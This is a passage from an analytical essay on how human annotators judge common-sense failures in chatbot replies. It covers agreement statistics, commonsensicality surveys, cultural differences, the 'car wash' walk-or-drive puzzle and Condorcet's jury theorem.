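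*TurnBench* (2026), which concerns the timing of turns in spoken conversation, still uses a similar method. Its annotators received training and took a qualification test, and three of them labelled each stretch of speech. A label was kept if at least two annotators chose it and roughly agreed on when the stretch began and ended. The scoring program ignored stretches without a majority. This keeps doubtful labels out of the answer key, but it also removes the hardest cases. A chatbot benchmark built this way would probably leave out many borderline failures of common sense.

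Annotators who secretly use a language model are a newer problem. ABC-Eval's common-sense task paid $0.92 per conversation, while Finch, Paek and Choi spent about two cents per conversation on ChatGPT for the same job. A worker could submit the model's answers and keep the difference, and could also use the model to pass the entrance test. Agreement statistics might not reveal this, because two workers who consult the same model will tend to give the same answers, so alpha could rise even though no person had judged anything. The ABC-Eval labels are almost certainly too old to be affected, but anyone who collects such labels today has to consider the problem.

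### Yes-or-no labels and overall quality

ABC-Eval annotators answer yes or no, but researchers can also ask for a grade. In *Commonsense-Focused Dialogues for Response Generation*, Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) had three workers score each reply from 1 to 10 for common-sense plausibility and told them to pay little attention to grammar. Human replies averaged 9.3. The best chatbot averaged 6.9, and its scores varied much more than those of the human replies.

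A grade can distinguish a slightly odd reply from an absurd one, but an average of 6.9 doesn't show how many replies failed. A consistently mediocre chatbot could get the same average as one that alternates between sense and nonsense. People may also disagree about what a 6 means. Finch and colleagues found that annotators agreed more on most of ABC-Eval's yes-or-no labels than on most ratings from 1 to 5.

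The common-sense label was one of the best predictors of the students' ratings, and it added information about quality that the other labels didn't supply. The students who rated the conversations did not label them, so the link can't come from one person's mood influencing both. But it is only a correlation, and a conversation with many senseless replies may have had other faults that the students disliked more.

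The common-sense label was less useful for ranking chatbots. In a test of four chatbots, with 32 conversations each, it showed a statistically significant difference in only two of the six possible pairs. The label for incorrect facts, a poor predictor of what students liked, showed one in all six pairs. Perhaps the four chatbots lacked common sense to about the same degree.

### What a single verdict is worth

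Finch, Paek and Choi report 81.9% agreement on common sense across the 1,634 ABC-Eval replies that two annotators labelled separately, and an F1 score of 55.6% for those marked as failures. We can calculate from these figures how the two sets of labels overlapped.

The annotators disagreed on 18.1% of 1,634 replies, or about 296. F1 here is twice the number of replies that both annotators marked, divided by the total number of marks they made. If both marked *b* replies, then

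F1 = 2*b* / (2*b* + 296) = 0.556

which gives *b* ≈ 185. Both annotators passed the remaining 1,153 replies. If we divide the 296 disagreements equally between the two annotators, we get this table:

| | Second annotator marks a failure | Second annotator passes the reply |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator marks a failure | 185 | 148 |
| First annotator passes the reply | 148 | 1,153 |

Each annotator marked about 333 replies, or 20.4%. Two people marking replies at random at that rate would agree on 0.204² + 0.796² ≈ 67.5% of them. The annotators agreed on 81.9%, so kappa is (0.819 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.44, close to the alpha in the Meena study.

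Most of the 400 conversations have only one annotator's verdict. The chance that a second annotator would agree is 89% (1,153 out of 1,301) if the first passed the reply, but 56% (185 out of 333) if the first marked a failure. A single pass is therefore fairly dependable, and a single failure is much less so.

The overall failure rate, which falls from 20% to 11% if both annotators must object, rises to 29% if either objection is enough.

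Common sense isn't unusually hard to label by this measure. In the same data, annotators agreed about self-contradictions on 93.1% of replies, far more often than they agreed about common sense, but kappa is only about 0.4 because self-contradictions were rare. Kappa was higher for incorrect facts, at about 0.65, perhaps because annotators can look facts up.

Average scores can be stable even when judgments of individual replies are unreliable. Adiwardana and colleagues evaluated the same version of Meena seven times on the fixed openings, with fresh replies each time, and its average of sensibleness and specificity had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points. Over hundreds of replies, one worker's harshness tends to cancel out another's leniency. Averaging doesn't show whether a particular reply failed, though, and it doesn't correct for harshness shared by the whole group. Crowd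 workers found 45% of XiaoIce's replies sensible, while four Google volunteers who labelled about a fifth of the same replies put the figure at 53%.

### How many annotators are enough

Asking more people makes a verdict more reliable. Suppose a user with a sore throat asks what to have for lunch and the chatbot suggests ice cream. Some people will find this silly and others soothing. If 60% of the population would call the suggestion senseless, a randomly chosen annotator has a 60% chance of saying so.

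With three annotators, a majority against the reply requires either three objections or exactly two. The probability is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432, or about 65%. The same calculation for other panels and other levels of opinion gives these chances that a majority of the panel will reject the reply:

| People who would call the reply senseless | 1 annotator | 3 annotators | 5 annotators | 31 annotators |
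|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 87% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% | over 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% |

Small panels work well when nearly everyone agrees. When opinion is split 60–40, going from one annotator to five raises the chance of matching the majority only from 60% to 68%, and even a panel of 31 sides with the minority about one time in eight. A panel of 30 would split 15–15 on the ice-cream reply about 8% of the time. Counting ties as failures, as Higashinaka and colleagues did, raises the reply's chance of rejection from 82% to 90%.

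These figures assume that the annotators are a random sample of the population and judge independently. Workers on one platform are not a random sample, and a bigger panel of them would only give a more precise estimate of what that platform's workers think.

Under a stricter standard, such as ABC-Eval's, a reply should fail only if a vast majority of people would reject it. If 60% of people call the ice-cream reply senseless, it should therefore pass. Yet a majority vote among five people would fail it 68% of the time, and a larger panel would fail it more often. Researchers who want to apply the stricter standard to people's own verdicts have to require more than a simple majority vote.

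Five annotators are too few to reliably tell the ice-cream reply from one that 90% of people would reject. If a rejection must be unanimous, they reject the ice-cream reply only 8% of the time, but they also fail to reject the other reply 41% of the time. With 30 annotators, at least 24 of whom must vote to reject, the ice-cream reply is rejected 2% of the time and the other 97%. However, at ABC-Eval's rate of $0.92 per conversation, labelling 400 conversations for common sense would cost about $11,000 with 30 annotators, compared with $370 with one.

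### "Does this make sense to you?" or "Would most people say so?"

An easier way to apply a vast-majority standard is to ask each annotator to estimate what other people would say. Under the Meena instructions, workers gave their own judgement. Under the fuller wording of ABC-Eval's common-sense rule, which Finch, Paek and Choi gave to ChatGPT, the annotator predicts what the vast majority would think. An annotator's own judgement could reasonably differ from that prediction. For example, someone who hates ice cream might find the chatbot's suggestion senseless and still realise that plenty of people would welcome it.

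The personal question has the advantage that people know their own reactions better than they know the public's. Each answer counts as one vote, so a large enough random sample will show how opinion divides. If the public is split 60–40 over a reply, a panel should be split too, and low agreement is then an accurate result. But individual quirks can skew the results of a small panel, as the table shows.

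The prediction question lets annotators set their quirks aside, so one who is allergic to peanuts needn't reject every reply that recommends peanut butter. One well-informed person could in principle replace a large panel, which suits a project that can afford only one annotator per reply.

A vast majority either would or wouldn't reject the reply, so when two annotators disagree about this, one of them has misjudged other people, unless they understand "vast" differently. If the ABC-Eval annotators were following that wording, many of the 296 disagreements were mistakes of this kind. Even a large panel can agree on the wrong answer if its members share a mistaken idea of what others think. Researchers can look for such errors by asking the same people whether they would reject the reply themselves and whether a vast majority would, then comparing the predictions with the actual votes.

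## How much common sense people share

An annotator can predict what a vast majority would think of a reply only if such a majority exists and people know roughly what it thinks. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, tested both conditions using short statements instead of chatbot replies. They recruited 2,046 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each of them 50 statements chosen at random from a collection of 4,407. Participants said whether they agreed with each statement and whether they thought most other people would. On average, 23 people rated each statement.

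Online participants wrote about a third of the statements. The rest came from news stories, US campaign emails, books of aphorisms and two databases of everyday knowledge that AI researchers use. The collection therefore included both "A ball is round" and "Without craftsmanship inspiration is a mere reed shaken in the wind". According to *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of seminar slides on the study (Liu, 2024), somebody had thought each statement self-evident or hoped to persuade others that it was. A collection with more aphorisms and fewer plain facts would have produced less agreement.

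### Consensus, awareness and commonsensicality

The usual definition of common sense is circular, as CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, a page from the researchers' own laboratory, points out. Common sense is what all sensible people know, and we recognise sensible people by their common sense. Whiting and Watts avoid the circle by counting everyone's answers, without deciding in advance who is sensible. They give each statement three scores:

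consensus = 2 × |share of people who agree − 0.5|

awareness = share of people who correctly predict whether the majority agrees

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Consensus is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. The vertical bars remove any minus sign, so a statement that everybody rejects has as much consensus as one that everybody accepts.

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) uses the same ratings and gives the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country" as a worked example. Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 agreed (86%), so consensus is 2 × |0.864 − 0.5| = 0.73. Awareness is 21/22 = 0.95, because 21 of the 22 correctly expected the majority to agree. Commonsensicality is √(0.73 × 0.95) = 0.83, or 83%.

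Because the formula multiplies the two scores, a statement rates highly only if both scores are high. If everyone accepted a statement but nobody expected others to accept it, an ordinary average would give it 50%, but its commonsensicality would be 0.

A majority of 86% gives a consensus score of only 73%, and a majority of 75% gives 50%. Small samples also inflate low scores. If the public were evenly divided on a statement, 23 raters would still lean one way by chance, and the consensus score would average about 17% instead of 0.

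A person's consensus is the share of statements on which they side with the majority, their awareness is the share on which they predict the majority opinion correctly, and their commonsensicality is again the square root of the product of the two. The median person had a commonsensicality of 79%, and most people's consensus and awareness were close together. A typical participant therefore disagreed with the majority on about one statement in five and mispredicted its opinion about as often. If chatbot replies resemble these statements, a single annotator's prediction of the majority opinion would be hardly more accurate than using their own opinion as the prediction.

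### What nearly everyone agrees on

The median statement had a commonsensicality of 70%, which lets us estimate roughly how divided people were over it. If awareness had been perfect, meaning that everybody predicted the majority correctly, consensus would be 0.70² = 0.49, with about 75% of people on the same side. If awareness had equaled consensus, consensus would be 0.70, with 85% on the same side. Awareness was generally higher than consensus but not perfect, so probably between 15% and 25% of people disagreed with the majority on a typical statement.

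Plain factual claims about the physical world scored highest. In Nguyen and colleagues' analysis, statements that raters classed as facts scored 9.4 points higher on average than those they classed as opinions. Statements about physical reality also scored higher than those about social life, and literal statements scored higher than figures of speech. Liu lists technology, natural science and geography among the high-scoring topics, and philosophy, social science and religion among the low-scoring ones.

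Although facts scored nine points higher than opinions on average, many opinions could still score higher than many facts. One widely shared belief, that experience is valuable in running a country, is not a concrete observation. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) therefore went too far in concluding that people shared *only* concrete observations, such as that gravity makes things fall. Still, the higher average for facts suggests that majority opinion is a more reliable guide when a chatbot lacks everyday knowledge, as in the heat-stroke reply, than when it shows poor judgement.

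How well people predict one another's opinions also depends on the topic. According to CSSLab, participants were almost perfectly calibrated on technical statements but systematically overestimated how many others would agree with statements about religion. An annotator predicting the public's reaction to a chatbot's remark about prayer might make the same mistake.

Whiting told Penn Today that age, education and political leaning did not significantly affect a person's score, but people who were better at understanding others' thoughts tended to score higher. Groups with similar scores could still hold different beliefs. For example, old and young people could each disagree with the majority on one statement in five, but on different statements.

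Whiting and Watts also measured how many beliefs everyone in a group shares. They call this pq common sense, where *p* is a fraction of the population and *q* is the fraction of statements on which all those people give the same response. Calculating it directly would require every person to rate every statement, about nine million ratings in total. The researchers had 102,300, so they trained a statistical model to predict the rest and did the calculation for 50 selected statements. According to Liu, about 8% of people agreed on a quarter of the statements, and almost nobody agreed on half. These figures are probably too high, because the model tended to overestimate agreement.

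The majority standard doesn't require people to share many beliefs at once. A panel judges one reply at a time, so a different group of people can make up the majority for each reply. Suppose that 85% of people accept each of 12 statements, and that their views on the statements are independent. Only 0.85¹², or 14%, will accept all twelve, although each statement has a large majority behind it. This is a bigger problem for anyone who writes down the right answers on everyone else's behalf, because that person probably disagrees with the majority on at least one of them.

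### Benchmarks with a single right answer

Researchers often test a language model's common sense with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with an answer key. They report the share of the model's answers that match the key.

In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked the answer keys of nine benchmarks, seven on common-sense reasoning and two on understanding other people's minds. They took 30 items from each and had 117 people answer on sliders from 0 to 100. On average, people's answers matched the key 69.7% of the time. The match was 88% on simple ethical questions, but only 45% on a task that involved telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, where guessing would give 50%. Participants gave an average supportiveness rating of 69 out of 100 to one remark marked unsupportive in the key: "There's nothing wrong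 with the quotations or discussing her art."

Nguyen and colleagues summarise recent audits in which relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the labels in common-sense benchmarks. That figure is a share of labels, whereas the 69.7% is a share of individual answers. If 70% of people agreed with each label, 30% of answers would differ from the key, but a majority vote wouldn't change any labels. "Up to a quarter" is also a worst case. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, including dark humour and moral permissibility, and relabelling would presumably contradict fewer labels in a benchmark about melting ice.

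People disagree somewhat even about simple factual items. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) examines noise, meaning variation between judgements that ought to be identical. In one part of the audit, crowd workers marked short sentences such as "He drinks milk" as plausible or implausible. The researchers measured how much the workers differed in overall leniency and how much they disagreed over particular sentences. Noise in the labels could change estimates of human performance by almost 10% in some cases, and estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%. If two chatbots are two points apart on such a benchmark, a different set of annotators might reverse their order.

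The same problem affects the human scores that researchers publish for comparison. On Social IQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, people reportedly match the answer key 90% of the time or less. Kejriwal and colleagues doubt that we can call the remaining answers wrong, because the key also came from human labels.

### Language models as survey respondents

In a study published in its final form in 2026, Nguyen and colleagues gave Whiting and Watts's survey to 35 language models. Each model answered both questions about all 4,407 statements, in separate chats so that one answer couldn't influence the other. The researchers then scored each model as if it were another participant, instead of using an answer key.

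Ten of the models were proprietary: five versions of GPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, three sizes of Claude 3, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Mistral-Large. The other 25 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from families such as LLaMA, Falcon, Flan-T5 and Qwen2. Only GPT-5 (August 2025) was released after mid-2024, so the results mostly describe old models.

Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the participants. The table gives a few of the scores as percentages.

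| Model | Released | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 58.8 | 64.1 | 61.4 |

Larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, by about 8.6 points for a tenfold increase in size. But Flan-T5-XXL, a fairly small model from 2022, scored higher than GPT-5, and it is hard to believe that Flan-T5-XXL has better judgement. GPT-5 predicted the majority's answer on 80% of statements but shared it on only 72%, so part of its low score comes from disagreeing with majorities it had correctly identified.

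Some of those majorities are weak evidence of public opinion. Claude 3 Opus lost points for disagreeing with "Eighty percent of success is showing up", although it correctly predicted that most people would agree, as 12 of 21 did. This vote counts as much toward a model's score as a unanimous one. If the public is divided 57 to 43, a new group of 21 people would produce the opposite majority about one time in four.

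Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that people also have an advantage over the models, because the participants' own votes determine the majority. When the researchers counted each model's vote too, its score rose by one or two points and the ranking hardly changed. Judging by the human median of 79.4%, this would have moved only one more model, an earlier version of GPT-4, into the upper half of participants.

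The scores had no significant link with users' preferences either. LMArena, a website where people put the same question to two unnamed models and choose the better answer, had ratings for 24 of the models. These ratings had a correlation of 0.22 with commonsensicality (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.57). With so few models the estimate is imprecise, so a moderate link is still possible. But users preferred one version of GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 about 63% of the time, although the two models' commonsensicality scores were only 1.6 points apart.

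Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model as an imaginary population. If a model had a 70% probability of answering yes, they counted 70% of that population as agreeing. They then gave each statement one commonsensicality score based on the model's imaginary population and another based on real people. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.43 at most, while scores from two random halves of the human participants correlated at 0.60.

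The real gap is probably wider, because each half contained only about 12 ratings per statement, while the researchers compared the models with the full sample, whose scores are less noisy. A standard correction for sample size puts the full sample's reliability at 2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75.

Many models did badly here because they were almost certain of their answers, so the populations they simulated were nearly unanimous on questions that divided real people. *Whose Norms?* (2026), a study of cultural and personal norms, similarly reports that models can match the majority's choice and still fail to match how divided people are. Such a chatbot may correctly predict which reply most people would accept but fail to predict that, for example, a third of people would object to it.

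### Whose majority?

Whiting and Watts first recruited 2,141 workers from one website. All but 10 were from the United States, and all the statements were in English, so "most people" meant most American workers on that website.

Majority opinion can differ between countries. *Common sense*, a paper on folk knowledge and medicine, mentions that women in China traditionally don't wash their hair for a month after giving birth. If a chatbot told a new mother to wash her hair, most Americans would probably see nothing wrong with the advice, but her grandmother in Hunan might find it reckless. Some benchmarks now allow for such differences. *Global PIQA* (2025), which covers more than 100 languages, marks questions as culturally specific if their answers vary between regions or languages, as they often do for traffic rules and social norms.

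A single country can also contain several majorities. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, put 611 questions about everyday customs to 25 people, five from each of five regions of India. They recorded an answer for a region if at least four of its five participants gave it. All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, but only 52 of these (39.4%) had the same answer in every region. The most common gift for new parents, for example, was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery with sweets in the Central region. One answer shared by all five regions was that tinted car windows are not allowed.

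Agreement was highest on traffic and transport, where all five regions gave the same answer to 22.6% of the questions, and lowest on festivals and rituals, at 1.8%. These rates are far below 39.4%, apparently because they include questions that some regions had no agreed answer to. People within a region often disagreed too. Each of the five regions answered 611 questions, and participants reached an agreed answer in 1,630 of the 3,055 cases, or 53%.

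Five people are far too few to represent a region of India, and under the strict matching rule, "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers. The questions also asked what people usually do, not what they would accept. Someone from the South who answered "bangles" would be unlikely to call a chatbot senseless for suggesting jewellery. The study therefore probably overstates how often people from different regions would reject each other's idea of a reasonable reply.

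A chatbot can treat one region's customs as the whole country's. Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight language models, most of them from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a question named the region, only 13% to 21% of the models' answers were fully correct, though most of the others were partly correct. When a question named no region and offered a choice of answers, the models picked those from the North and Central regions more often than they would have by chance, and those from the East and West less often.

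*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) studies judgements closer to those that chatbot annotators make. Native Arabic annotators rated the cultural appropriateness of language models' replies from 1 (strongly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate). Each of the 50 replies with the widest spread of ratings had received both a 1 and a 5. The researchers picked these replies for their disagreement, so the result doesn't show how common such splits are. But annotators who share a native language can evidently reach opposite verdicts on the same reply, and an average rating of 3 would hide this.

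Developers can replace an American panel with annotators from the country where people will use the chatbot. These annotators will know the local customs better, but they may agree with one another less. In *Whose Norms?*, people agreed least when they judged scenarios from their own country, perhaps because familiarity makes norms seem more nuanced and negotiable. If the same holds for chatbot replies, local panels will produce narrower majorities.

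## Whether the majority defines the right reply or only points to it

Even when a large local panel rejects a reply almost unanimously, it isn't obvious why the panel's opinion should count. The case against the reply has these steps:

1. Common sense is what the great majority of people hold.
2. This reply contradicts what the great majority hold.
3. A reply that contradicts common sense fails.
4. So the reply fails.

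The third step is easy to overlook, and people could accept it for two different reasons. They might think that majority opinion makes a reply right or wrong, so a full count of opinions would settle the question. Or they might think that majorities are usually right about such things, in which case the votes are only evidence, and we can conclude at most that the reply probably fails.

### Would the verdict change if the poll did?

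Majority opinion plausibly makes a reply right in matters of manners, because whether a reply is rude depends on how people take it. Suppose a user wants help with a note to a colleague whose father has died, and the chatbot's draft opens with a joke about the inheritance. This would be appalling in most places, but kind and normal in a community where nearly everyone found such jokes comforting.

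Facts, however, do not depend on majority opinion. If a rumour persuaded 95% of people that heat stroke is good for you, heat stroke would still kill people, and a chatbot that called it healthy would still be wrong.

One way to test this is to ask whether the verdict on the reply should reverse if public opinion reversed and everything else stayed the same. If so, opinion makes the reply right or wrong; otherwise, it is at best evidence. Everything else has to stay the same because opinion often changes for a good reason. If doctors found a pill that made heat stroke harmless, most people would stop calling heat stroke dangerous. The verdict on the chatbot would also soften, but it would soften because of the pill, not because opinion had changed.

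For some replies, the majority defines only part of what makes them right. Whether a peanut cake is a suitable present for a host depends partly on local custom and partly on whether the host has an allergy, which majority opinion can't change.

A researcher could avoid the question by treating "lacks common sense" as a label that a reply gets whenever enough people would vote to apply it. The definitions in the integrated taxonomy and ABC-Eval both allow this. But then the label shows only how people would vote, and a developer needs some further reason to change the chatbot because of it.

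A panel can also be wrong about manners, since custom depends on a whole community and 30 annotators are a small sample of it. Their votes are always evidence of what most people think. The two readings differ on whether that opinion determines which reply is right.

### The car wash question

In early 2026 an everyday question became a popular way to show that chatbots lack common sense. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces it to a Mastodon user who told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" All four told him to walk.

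In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) repeated the question for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain its choice. Forty-two of the 53 chose "walk", usually on the grounds that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right in all ten runs, and 33 were never right.

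Many people had objected that humans would fail too, so Opper also had 10,000 people choose between the same two answers through Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements. Of these, 71.5% said "drive". Only seven of the models did better than that over ten runs.

"Drive" is the right answer because a car wash can't clean a car that is still at home. It would still be right if only 40% of people had chosen it instead of 71.5%, and the poll would then have shown that most people got the question wrong. By the test above, majority opinion is only evidence of the right answer in this case.

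A majority of 71.5% isn't very strong evidence either. It gives a consensus score of only 43% on Whiting and Watts's scale. If five people were chosen at random from such a population, most of them would favor walking about one time in seven.

Requiring a larger majority to reject a reply makes the problem worse. If a reply fails only when nine people in ten would reject it, "walk" might pass, because more than a quarter of the participants gave that answer. Most of them would presumably change their answer if somebody asked where the car was. A vast-majority standard therefore makes more sense if it refers to what people would say after a moment's thought, which a quick poll doesn't measure.

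### Were the people paying attention?

Wunderlich admits that the participants had two buttons and "no time to think". But random button-pressing can't easily explain the result. If everyone who read the question properly chose "drive" and everyone else pressed a button at random, half of the random presses would also be "drive", so 28.5% wrong answers would require 57% of the participants to have guessed. It seems more likely that many people read quickly, noticed the short distance and made the same mistake as the models.

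Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, paid trained annotators $35 an hour to judge everyday choices with a similar hidden requirement, and 96.5% of their ratings were right. This figure is somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only questions on which at least four of the five raters agreed. But the gap between the poll's 71.5% and the annotators' 96.5% suggests that the poll underestimates people's common sense, and that anyone who uses a human baseline needs to know how hard the humans were trying.

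### Is the question ambiguous?

Jo points out that the question never mentions where the car is. The user might only want to book an appointment, or the car might already be at the car wash. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* reports that some people on social media blamed the testers for giving too little information.

*The Car Wash Test*, an essay on the same puzzle, bases its answer on Grice's maxims. If the user mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume that the user is with the car, that the car runs and that the user wants it washed at the nearby car wash. The choice between walking and driving supports this, since a person whose only car is already at the car wash can't drive there.

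Missing information doesn't explain the models' mistakes very well either. In Jo's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the question wrong in all 20 trials when it had no special instructions. When the prompt included a profile of the user, with a Honda Civic parked in her driveway, the model was right in 6 of 20. When the prompt instead told the model to set out the situation and the task before recommending anything, it was right in 17 of 20. So describing the purpose of the trip helped more than information about the car's location. The experiment tested one model on one question, with a distance of 100 metres.

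A chatbot could also ask what the user means. Two IBM researchers quoted in the article think people would soon find this annoying, and they are probably right when most readers can work out the question with a little thought.

### Distance and purpose

Li and colleagues looked more closely at what determines a model's answer by using seven open-weight models, which let them measure how strongly each one leaned towards "walk" or "drive" instead of just recording its choice. When the car wash was 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking on all six wordings of the question.

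The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where distance ought to matter. A model that treated the car as essential would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance. But the preference for walking declined with distance in much the same way on both trips, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The purpose of the trip moved every model towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which wasn't enough at short distances. The six failing models switched to "drive" only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

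The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. But its preference for walking was weak even when the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it favour driving. Li and colleagues also altered parts of the question, and found that changing the distance affected the answers more than changing the purpose. They treat this comparison as only a rough guide because the size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement wording.

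A model can give the majority's answer without the majority's reason. In Wunderlich's test, two versions of Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. An annotator who saw only the word "drive" would accept this reply, but might call it senseless after reading the explanation.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions to test whether a model reasons well or just happens to prefer the right answer. In each pair, a small edit reverses the right answer. In one, a couch that is too heavy to carry becomes a lamp. They tested ten models, using the versions available in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly in almost every trial in which the hidden requirement applied, but it also acted on the requirement in 18% of the trials in which the edit had removed it, compared with 10% for the human raters. Only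 DeepSeek V4 Pro told the two kinds of question apart as well as the raters did.

### Newer models

The February figures no longer describe the best chatbots. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a poll taken no later than late summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 all said to drive, and each explained that the car has to be at the car wash. In an earlier Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.8 said to drive but GPT-5.5 still said to walk.

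Four single answers can't show how often a model gets the question wrong, and the question had also become famous. Marina Danilevsky, one of the IBM researchers, said the viral examples no longer work because models have learned them from the internet. A correct answer to the original wording may therefore come more from memory than from judgement.

Chatbots still struggled with less familiar versions in July. Li and colleagues asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and on average the ten models chose driving only 46% of the time. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 tasks that had an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and included numbers that made them look like calculation problems. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along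 with it in 54.8% of cases. The researchers had selected tasks that a strong model failed, so this isn't an estimate of how often chatbots make such mistakes in ordinary use.

The models often had the knowledge they needed. When Wu and colleagues removed the distracting task and asked again, models could frequently supply the fact they had failed to use. Jo found something similar in a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026). With the short instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 trials. When the same instructions were part of a longer prompt for an interview-coaching product, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. One reply first recommended walking, then correctly explained why the car had to be at the car wash.

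On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, the leading models have caught up with people. Nine people with no special training averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in the original tests. By June 2026 Claude Fable had reached 81.9%, according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on benchmark records. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 in September. With only nine people tested, the human average could easily be several points too high or too low.

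### When most people are wrong

A narrow majority got the car wash question right, but majorities get other questions wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large, historic city there, but the capital is Harrisburg.

A chatbot that answers "Harrisburg" contradicts most of these people. Like the fact about shared birthdays, this correct answer could count as a failure of common sense, especially if the annotator also thinks the capital is Philadelphia.

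TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, tests whether a model answers truthfully or repeats common misconceptions and urban legends. Its 817 questions cover subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The test was very difficult for models that had learned to imitate human writing, but it is now largely solved. FutureAGI's *What Is TruthfulQA?* (2026) reports that by May 2026 models from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Llama 4 families, along with Claude Opus 4.7, scored above 85% on one of the test's multiple-choice versions.

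A chatbot that does well on TruthfulQA will sometimes have to contradict the people who rate it. The majority label can still be correct, because a common misconception isn't always held by a majority. If 30% of people believe an urban legend, a large random panel will almost always vote against it. But if more than half of the annotator pool shares the mistake, the label is likely to be wrong, and adding annotators makes that more likely.

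### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when a majority vote is a good guide to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists the ingredients of his result: a choice between two options, a majority vote, and simple assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. In the standard version, each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct option, *p* is greater than one half, and one voter's mistake makes no difference to the chance that another voter is mistaken. For an odd number of voters *n*,

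probability that the majority is correct = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. Under these assumptions, the probability rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

The earlier figures for panels of different sizes come from the same formula, but in those figures *p* was the share of the public that would reject a reply. A larger panel was therefore more likely to match public opinion, whether or not the public was right. The formula gives the probability that a panel is correct only if *p* is each person's chance of being correct. If that chance is 40%, a panel of five is right 32% of the time and a panel of 31 is right 13% of the time.

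Prelec and colleagues observed this effect when they asked art professionals to estimate the prices of twentieth-century artworks. For a $100,000 piece, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals reasonably leaned towards a low price because they knew that expensive works are rare. The vote counted this shared knowledge again for every member of the panel.

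Dietrich and Spiekermann stress in *Jury Theorems* that jury theorems assume an objectively correct option. The theorems therefore support using the majority's answer as evidence about heat stroke or car washes. They can't show that majority approval makes a joke in a condolence note acceptable, but they do apply to the factual question of whether most people in a community would accept it.

### Errors that people share

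Independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". People read the same news and remember the same half-truths, and annotators also see the same words. If "50 meters" misleads one of them, it will probably mislead others.

Suppose that 80% of questions are straightforward and each person has an 80% chance of answering one correctly. The other 20% are misleading, and each person has only a 30% chance of getting one right. Across all questions, a person is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of the time.

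If mistakes were independent, a panel of five such people would be right 84% of the time, and a panel of 31 about 99% of the time. But people's mistakes cluster on the misleading questions. A panel of five is right about 94% of the time on straightforward questions and 16% on misleading ones, which gives 79% overall. A panel of a million is almost always right about the straightforward questions and almost always wrong about the misleading ones, so its overall success rate is 80%, barely higher than that of the panel of five.

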